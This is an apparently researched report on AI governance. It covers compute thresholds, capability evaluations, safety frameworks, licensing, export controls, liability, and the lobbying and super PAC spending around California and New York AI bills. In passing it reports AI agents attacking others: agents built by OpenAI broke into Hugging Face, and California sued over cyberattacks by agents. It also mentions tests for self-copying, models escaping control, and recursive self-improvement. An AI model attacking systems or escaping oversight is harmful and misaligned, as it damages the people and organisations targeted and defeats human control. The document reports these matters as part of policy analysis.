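Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why computation is convenient for regulators. It is easy to measure, and large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because anyone can copy them. Developers can also calculate how much computation they will use before training starts, and most companies never come near the threshold. If legal duties depended on dangerous abilities instead, officials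 would have to test every model to find out which ones the law covered.

But the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gains from better algorithms at around 400 percent a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

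Some advanced models already seem to fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer operations than this to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on his statement, he said that reliance on the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, agents built by OpenAI broke into a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check this,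 since AI companies usually keep their training figures secret.

Computation spent after the main training run also weakens thresholds. Developers now improve a trained model's reasoning with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Ball notes that many older thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. The EU Act and SB 53 partly solved this by counting later rounds of training. According to an anonymous forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish's figures also include this later training. If so, efficiency explains most of Anthropic's low totals.

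None of these laws counts the computation that a model uses while answering a question. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses about a hundred times as much computation. It may give a much better answer as a result, but it gets no closer to the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. As hardware gets cheaper, smaller firms will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, and legislators have moved partway towards this by adding a revenue test. In July 2025 a California State Assembly analysis described an amendment to SB 53 that limited the bill's main duties to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, to spare startups. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million.

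Anthropic's proposed framework, which sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, covers a developer only if its annual AI revenue also exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a 10²⁵ cutoff would impose costs on smaller developers and favour well-funded laboratories, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. That would be a serious problem if computation were the only test, but a startup that crossed 10²⁵ would be exempt until it also reached one of the financial thresholds.

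Many people share credit for compute thresholds. Sastry worked at OpenAI, Heim at GovAI, the research institute that Open Philanthropy has funded, and their co-authors included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They name Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to highlight the role of computation in governing AI. Their paper appeared in February 2024, after Biden had signed his order and EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold, so it can't have been the source of either number.

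The evidence of EA-funded influence on Biden's order is better. The RAND chief executive's remark to his staff about a "key executive action" links EA-funded work to the order, though it doesn't show who chose the 10²⁶ threshold.

The origin of the EU's compute threshold is harder to trace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes a group of 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry who advised the European Commission, and reports that a commissioner strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on their work. But the Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so the group's advice is a better explanation for the Act's general approach than for its threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

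### Capability tests and government institutes

A test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do, while a compute threshold gives only a rough indication. Evaluators have the model attempt tasks such as planning a biological attack, breaking into a computer network or copying itself to another machine. If it succeeds, the developer can add safeguards or withhold the model. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because the evaluators may have failed to draw out an ability that users will later find.

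Researchers at AI companies did much to turn this into a policy proposal. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose lead author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, along with documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published the same year. EA-funded researchers also worked on the idea, and some later joined the companies, so judging by employers alone probably understates the movement's role.

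The EU requires testing for models that pose a systemic risk, while the US federal government relies on cooperation. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then submit those models for government review before release, which gives them time to fix any flaws the reviewers find.

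Events explain this order better than EA lobbying does. Trump had begun his term by telling officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI. Then Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing software, and experts concluded that other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar abilities or soon would. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in February 2026 that the politics had shifted mostly because AI was becoming more capable. Earlier research on testing may have given officials a method, but the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want one.

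Governments need staff who can carry out such tests or check a company's results. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but has no power to forbid their release. The United States created a similar institute under Biden, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both are government bodies, although donors may have paid for some of their specialists' earlier training.

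New York now has an institute too. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a centre at Binghamton University, launched with $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks.

### Published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The framework is meant to stop the company from making those decisions under commercial pressure, when a finished model is waiting for release. Publishing it also lets outsiders check whether the company keeps its promises.

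Anthropic adopted the first well-known voluntary safety framework in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. Evaluators now at METR, a nonprofit that critics associate with EA, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks. People close to the movement therefore played a large part in shaping the voluntary rules, along with companies that preferred to write their own.

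California turned the practice into law with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, approves of the approach, arguing in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

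In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding his AI bill, SB 53. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the recommendations of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on empirical research, history and simulations. An Assembly committee then adopted a further recommendation from the report by requiring developers to state their capability thresholds.

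Opponents also shaped the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue test and excluding models below the compute threshold. EA-linked evaluators can claim some credit for the idea of a safety framework, but the law's final scope owes at least as much to Newsom's experts and the bill's opponents.

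Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, two have since moved to Coefficient Giving, Cuéllar to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI. Michael Chen, who worked on it at Oxford, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. An expert's current employer therefore doesn't reliably show who funded the expert's earlier proposals.

The arrangement's weakness is that companies still choose their own standards. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state set them instead and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names the panel's four members. One, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, was also a primary author of Sastry and colleagues' paper. The others were Rob Reich, a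 Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI safety institute, and two former White House officials, Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman.

### Incident reporting

The government needs incident reports to learn what went wrong, because frameworks describe only what a company intends to do. Without these reports, a developer that loses control of a model in a test could quietly fix the fault while its competitors made the same mistake. With reports from several companies, the government might spot a pattern before anyone gets hurt.

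SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. Newsom's panel wants to cut California's 15 days to 48 hours and require companies to report more kinds of incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A short deadline helps officials contain an ongoing attack, but the first report may be wrong about its cause.

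The California bill exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid, but it also prevents researchers and journalists from examining the reports for themselves.

Penalties may be too small to change much. New York's RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. For a company of that size, the embarrassment of a public violation would probably matter more than the fine.

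Nobody can trace incident reporting rules for AI to EA-funded work the way they can trace safety frameworks to METR's evaluators. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, and in 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to disclose data breaches. A legislator could have copied either scheme without having heard of existential risk. EA-funded groups have supported reporting rules for AI, but so have many others, and one can't tell from the texts of the laws whose support mattered.

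### Licensing

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Licensing is meant to prevent harms that companies can't undo, such as thousands of people learning from a model how to make a weapon. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, and if the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market.

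Regulators have long licensed medicines and nuclear plants. For AI, the best-documented EA-linked contribution is the plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated in Congress in April 2023. It came before Sam Altman's testimony in favour of licensing that May and the Blumenthal-Hawley proposal in September, so it may have influenced the two senators. But Altman's testimony was far more prominent, and he ran the company that had made ChatGPT.

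The closest current proposals mostly reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and it would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The $1 billion and 50-person figures also appear in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

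Under Anthropic's bill, the model stays on the market if the evidence is unclear. That protects companies from an official who is too cautious or politically hostile. It also means the government must prove its case while the danger is still only a forecast, and the company will hold much of the evidence.

Newsom's panel wants to go further by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and by limiting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audits of that practice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. None of these measures would make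 developers seek approval for each new model.

### Chip export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips mainly to keep China's armed forces and AI companies from catching up. Exporters need a licence for covered chips, and the Commerce Department can refuse to grant one. Some AI safety researchers also like the controls because they limit how many organisations can train frontier models, and because chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers.

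Security agencies have a stronger claim to most of the credit for chip export controls than for any other rule. The Commerce Department introduced the first sweeping controls in October 2022 on national security grounds. By then, EA donors had funded some of the research available to officials, including a study of AI chips that Georgetown's CSET published in 2020. Officials could therefore have used EA-funded analysis, but this doesn't show that they would have decided differently without it.

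In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had been shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

In November 2026 the department tightened the rules again, because Chinese developers had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the computing power in the clusters that train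 frontier models. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which chips might be diverted. Members of both parties now want to add further restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it without a regulator telling them how. It doesn't require lawmakers to list dangerous capabilities or set a compute threshold. But victims must usually show that the company's conduct caused their losses, and they can't collect more than the company owns. A lawsuit might also be impossible after the worst outcomes that effective altruists worry about, because the people or companies involved might no longer exist.

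Judges developed liability law over centuries, so EA deserves little credit for the principle. Jaan Tallinn lists liability laws among his funding priorities, and some EA-funded researchers have studied how to adapt them to AI. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product, cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

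American courts may settle some of these questions before legislators do. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Arguing that a customer misused the product does little to help a developer whose own agents carried out the attack. If Bonta wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to pay for outside checks, even where no statute requires them.

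### Dean Ball's private governance scheme

Ball's framework relies on that fear of lawsuits instead of a mandate. Ball, a policy researcher, wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit, and at two free-market institutions, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. He doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI, and he worries about the political incentives it would face. Under his scheme, the government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A developer could choose one of them or stay out. If it met the body's heightened standard of care, it would be protected from private suits for damages (tort claims) over its customers' misuse of its models.

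The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and Ball hopes this competition would reveal which methods work. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, so he proposes government oversight and other safeguards. Even with good certifiers, developers' incentive to get certified depends on how much they fear being sued. The more they expect to lose in court, the more the protection is worth to them, but it could also deprive people harmed by a customer's misuse of a claim against the only defendant able to pay.

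Ball favors private regulators, but he agrees with EA-funded researchers on several points. Like them, he focuses on frontier developers and on grave harms such as cyberattacks and physical injury, and he wants outside verification. His list of possible safeguards includes public information about risks and government testing for national security threats before release. They disagree mainly over who should write the standards and whether companies may decline to follow them. His acknowledgements include Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his warnings about AI, and Adam Thierer, a prominent critic of AI regulation, so he developed the scheme in conversation with people from both camps.

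California has adopted something close to Ball's proposal. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, lets the state give credentials to independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers don't have to hire one, but an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. That is a weaker reward than the protection Ball proposed. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors of compliance with state AI laws to register and bars them from evaluating their own earlier work.

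Newsom's panel has already recommended making independent testing compulsory. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but it would also remove the competition for customers that Ball was counting on to improve the standards. California's legislators can take up the recommendations in the session that begins in December 2026, before it is clear how many developers would have volunteered.

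## Campaigns for legislation and spending on elections

Until 2023, EA-funded groups that worked on AI policy mostly wrote papers and advised officials. Then ChatGPT made AI a public issue, and some of them began to campaign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Less than a year later, the center's political arm sponsored a bill in California.

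In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and effective altruism's best-known donor, funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to the movement who was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics and finished a distant second in the Democratic primary.

American law treats lobbying and election spending differently. A charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that covers it, can lobby only within limits and may not take sides in an election. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. An advocacy group, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit and can support candidates, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, but it doesn't have to name them publicly.

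A super PAC can take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. An ordinary PAC can give directly to candidates, but only from donations of limited size. Anthropic's PAC, for example, relies on voluntary donations from employees, who can each give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

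A political network often includes several of these bodies, which makes its money harder to trace. If an advocacy group gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group as the donor, and the public may never learn where the group got the money.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help to draft and promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the clearest tie to EA donors, because Open Philanthropy had given more than $9 million to its sister charity in 2022 and 2023. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. Economic Security Project Action, whose founders included Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, had campaigned for guaranteed income and against monopolies.

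The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

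The restriction on release was the most important difference from the laws that followed. Under it, a company could have written, published and fully followed a plan and still have broken the law because the plan was not good enough. A court would have judged the plan, perhaps after a disaster, and AI has no settled engineering standards to guide that judgment.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, eight other California Democrats in Congress and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks. Others said the bill would deter startups and anyone who publishes a model's weights for others to download. The $100 million floor addressed most of the complaint about startups. The concern about open models was harder to address, because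 developers can't supervise how others use published weights but might still have to defend their precautions in court.

Anthropic also withheld its support at first, despite its many personal ties to EA. In July it asked for amendments, and in August Wiener accepted several. He dropped a proposed new state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also weakened the standard of care and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and both houses passed it by large majorities.

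Opponents called the bill the work of effective altruists and "doomers", and pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that might sell safety testing to the developers the bill covered. His financial interest was a fair concern with a clear remedy, and he gave up his stake. The broader charge about the movement's role was true of one sponsor, but it didn't explain why the other two sponsors and the actors' union supported the bill, and it had no bearing on whether the release restriction was workable.

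Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and did not mention effective altruism in his veto message. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting. He said rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

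Newsom's first objection, to the compute threshold, can't have been decisive by itself, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold. The later law left out the restriction on release, which the companies had fought hardest. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to him than his veto message implied, but he may also have changed his mind after his own expert group reported between the two decisions.

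### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure and left developers to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. Encode, now called Encode AI, returned as a sponsor, as did the economic group through its California branch. The Secure AI Project, a new nonprofit, replaced the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund as a sponsor. Its co-founder Nick Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy and run FTX's grant-making fund, so the EA tie continued through different people.

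Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would have preferred a federal standard but backed a state one because Congress had not acted. The Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

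In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 because it barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores recalls "furious pushback from the industry" and a clash with Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed the bar on release. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the changes also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, in line with California's.

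| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer release a model that poses an unreasonable risk? | No | The law does not forbid it | The law does not forbid it, though the first version did |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Legislators removed it | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
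| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computation would have risked a first fine of $10 million, and one that had spent $1 billion would have risked $100 million. Under the two laws that passed, either developer would risk $1 million. Safety campaigners with EA ties helped put frontier AI on the agenda in two large states, but in both they had to give up the duty that would have cost companies the most.

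### The fight over preemption

Technology companies complained that each state might write a different set of rules. A single national standard would be cheaper to follow, and some safety advocates wanted one too, but the two groups disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them.

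Much of the opposition came from people with no connection to EA. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Unions wanted states to stay free to protect workers. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media worried about chatbots and fake sexual images, which several states had already passed laws against. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon attacked the measure as a favour to big technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known it was in the bill when she voted for it.

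Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with the ban's supporters and then rejected it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. EA-funded groups had lobbied for that result and may have helped draw attention to the provision. But one movement can't account for a 98-vote margin, particularly a movement whose members are mostly on the left, when a Republican Senate was voting on a Republican bill.

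Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration also went to state legislators directly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays an Axios report that officials had pressured Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills that would have required safety measures and transparency from AI companies.

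By May 2026 Platformer judged that Congress had become even less likely to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the administration, which was now considering government reviews of new models. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but later events support his judgment, as Congress had still not passed a general ban on state AI laws by the November elections.

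### The money behind the super PACs

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks after the 99–1 vote. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost, and other politicians noticed. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

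Four people supplied about 93 percent of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised, according to federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. All four stand to gain or lose from AI rules, because Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and Brockman had a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Musk's lawyer at a trial that spring.

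The network had announced a larger sum. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid pledges may explain part of the gap. The network also has an advocacy group, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backed Leading the Future. His family fund was an early donor to the Horizon fellowship, so a network's donor list doesn't reliably show which camp its donors belong to.

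The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. It is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Carson previously ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Eric Gastfriend funded in its early days. Public First's parent, the advocacy group Public First Action, told Axios in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) adds that $20 million of this had arrived in the previous ten days.

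Anthropic (2026), the largest publicly known donor, said in a July statement that it was giving Public First Action a second $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million, and that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction surprised people who had expected the company to pay for advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* warned that without the money, candidates who favoured safety rules might be outspent by even more than they feared.

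The restriction on Anthropic's donation has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's public education, the group can spend other donors' gifts on elections instead. But the restriction does mean that headlines about Anthropic buying seats in Congress were wrong about where the company's own money went.

Anthropic staff gave directly to Public First's super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six gifts, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. The gifts total $3.15 million, and all but Amodei's arrived in June, in about the two weeks before the New York primary. The donors own shares in an AI company and also say they fear what AI could do, and a filing can't show which motive led them to give.

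It is therefore hard to say how much EA donors spent. When Public First Action announced its $80 million, Anthropic had given the first $20 million, so about $60 million had come from others, most of whom the public can't identify. Some may be effective altruists. Citation Needed does not name Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn among the donors, but donors who prefer privacy can give to the parent group. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised both sides, noting that Brockman gives in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Secrecy is more awkward for Public First because it campaigns for transparency from AI companies and invites suspicion that its hidden donors come from EA.

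### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. He was running for Congress in a rich, safely Democratic part of Manhattan, on a platform that included independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. Bores wrote that the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no other politician would try to regulate AI. He was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat in that election cycle.

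The attack drew in donors on the other side, who together spent more than twice as much. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives most of the figures below. The sums for Think Big and the Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, come from the filings.

| Spender | Amount | Side | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | $8.2 million | Against Bores | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
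| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | $13.2 million | For Bores | Anthropic staff, Public First Action and others |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | For Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | For Bores | AI workers and people with links to EA and AI safety |
| Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher | The former mayor's own fortune |

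News reports usually put Public First's share at about $15 million, perhaps because they include later filings. DREAM NYC has the clearest link to EA of the groups in the table, and it supplied about a tenth of the super PAC money on Bores's side. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won by about 39 percent to 35 (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*).

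Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost, and the industry's network could claim credit, though his supporters could answer that he had nearly closed the gap. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, but by May every poll had him and his opponent within four points of each other. On Kalshi, a betting market, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. The attacks also won him sympathetic national coverage.

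Nobody can separate the effect of the AI money from the other influences on the race. Lasher was the protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had Hochul's endorsement. Bloomberg alone spent more to elect him than Leading the Future spent to stop Bores. The advertisements against Bores attacked his past job at Palantir, so voters could have turned against him without having an opinion on the RAISE Act. Lasher also gave the industry little reason to expect his support. He had called for a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies.

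Leading the Future's win seems to have hurt it afterwards. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's syndicated account of the results, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action's fundraising also jumped in the days around the primary.

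### The November 2026 results

Both networks spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Watchdogs told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres.

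Including its allies, the side that wanted more regulation had spent somewhat more. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's tally of filings up to 20 October, which gives about $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards and about $34 million for Leading the Future. After the election, Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million. Late advertising alone is unlikely to explain why this is so much more than the filings had shown two weeks earlier. The figure may include spending on state races, gifts to other committees and issue advertisements.

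*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, reports that Democrats won control of Congress. According to NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by the Public First network won their seats (59 percent). The Leading the Future network had 41 winners out of 48 (85 percent), with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's rate is higher mainly because it backed so many candidates in safe seats, so the rate is weak evidence of whether its money persuaded anyone.

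Leading the Future lost its largest bet on a competitive race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Later filings put the sum at $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

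Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so the results don't support Carson's description of them as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent about $1.6 million in the primary to help the Republican candidate, while Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $310,000 on the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, won. A national swing to the Democrats explains that result and South Carolina's more simply than anyone's position on AI does.

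Much of voters' anger about AI concerned things that EA-funded groups seldom work on. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin after campaigning on unease about data centres. People may oppose a data centre because of its electricity use, its noise or its owner's politics, without having thought about extinction. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, wants strict rules on AI and had reason to emphasise the risk of extinction, but he ranked it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

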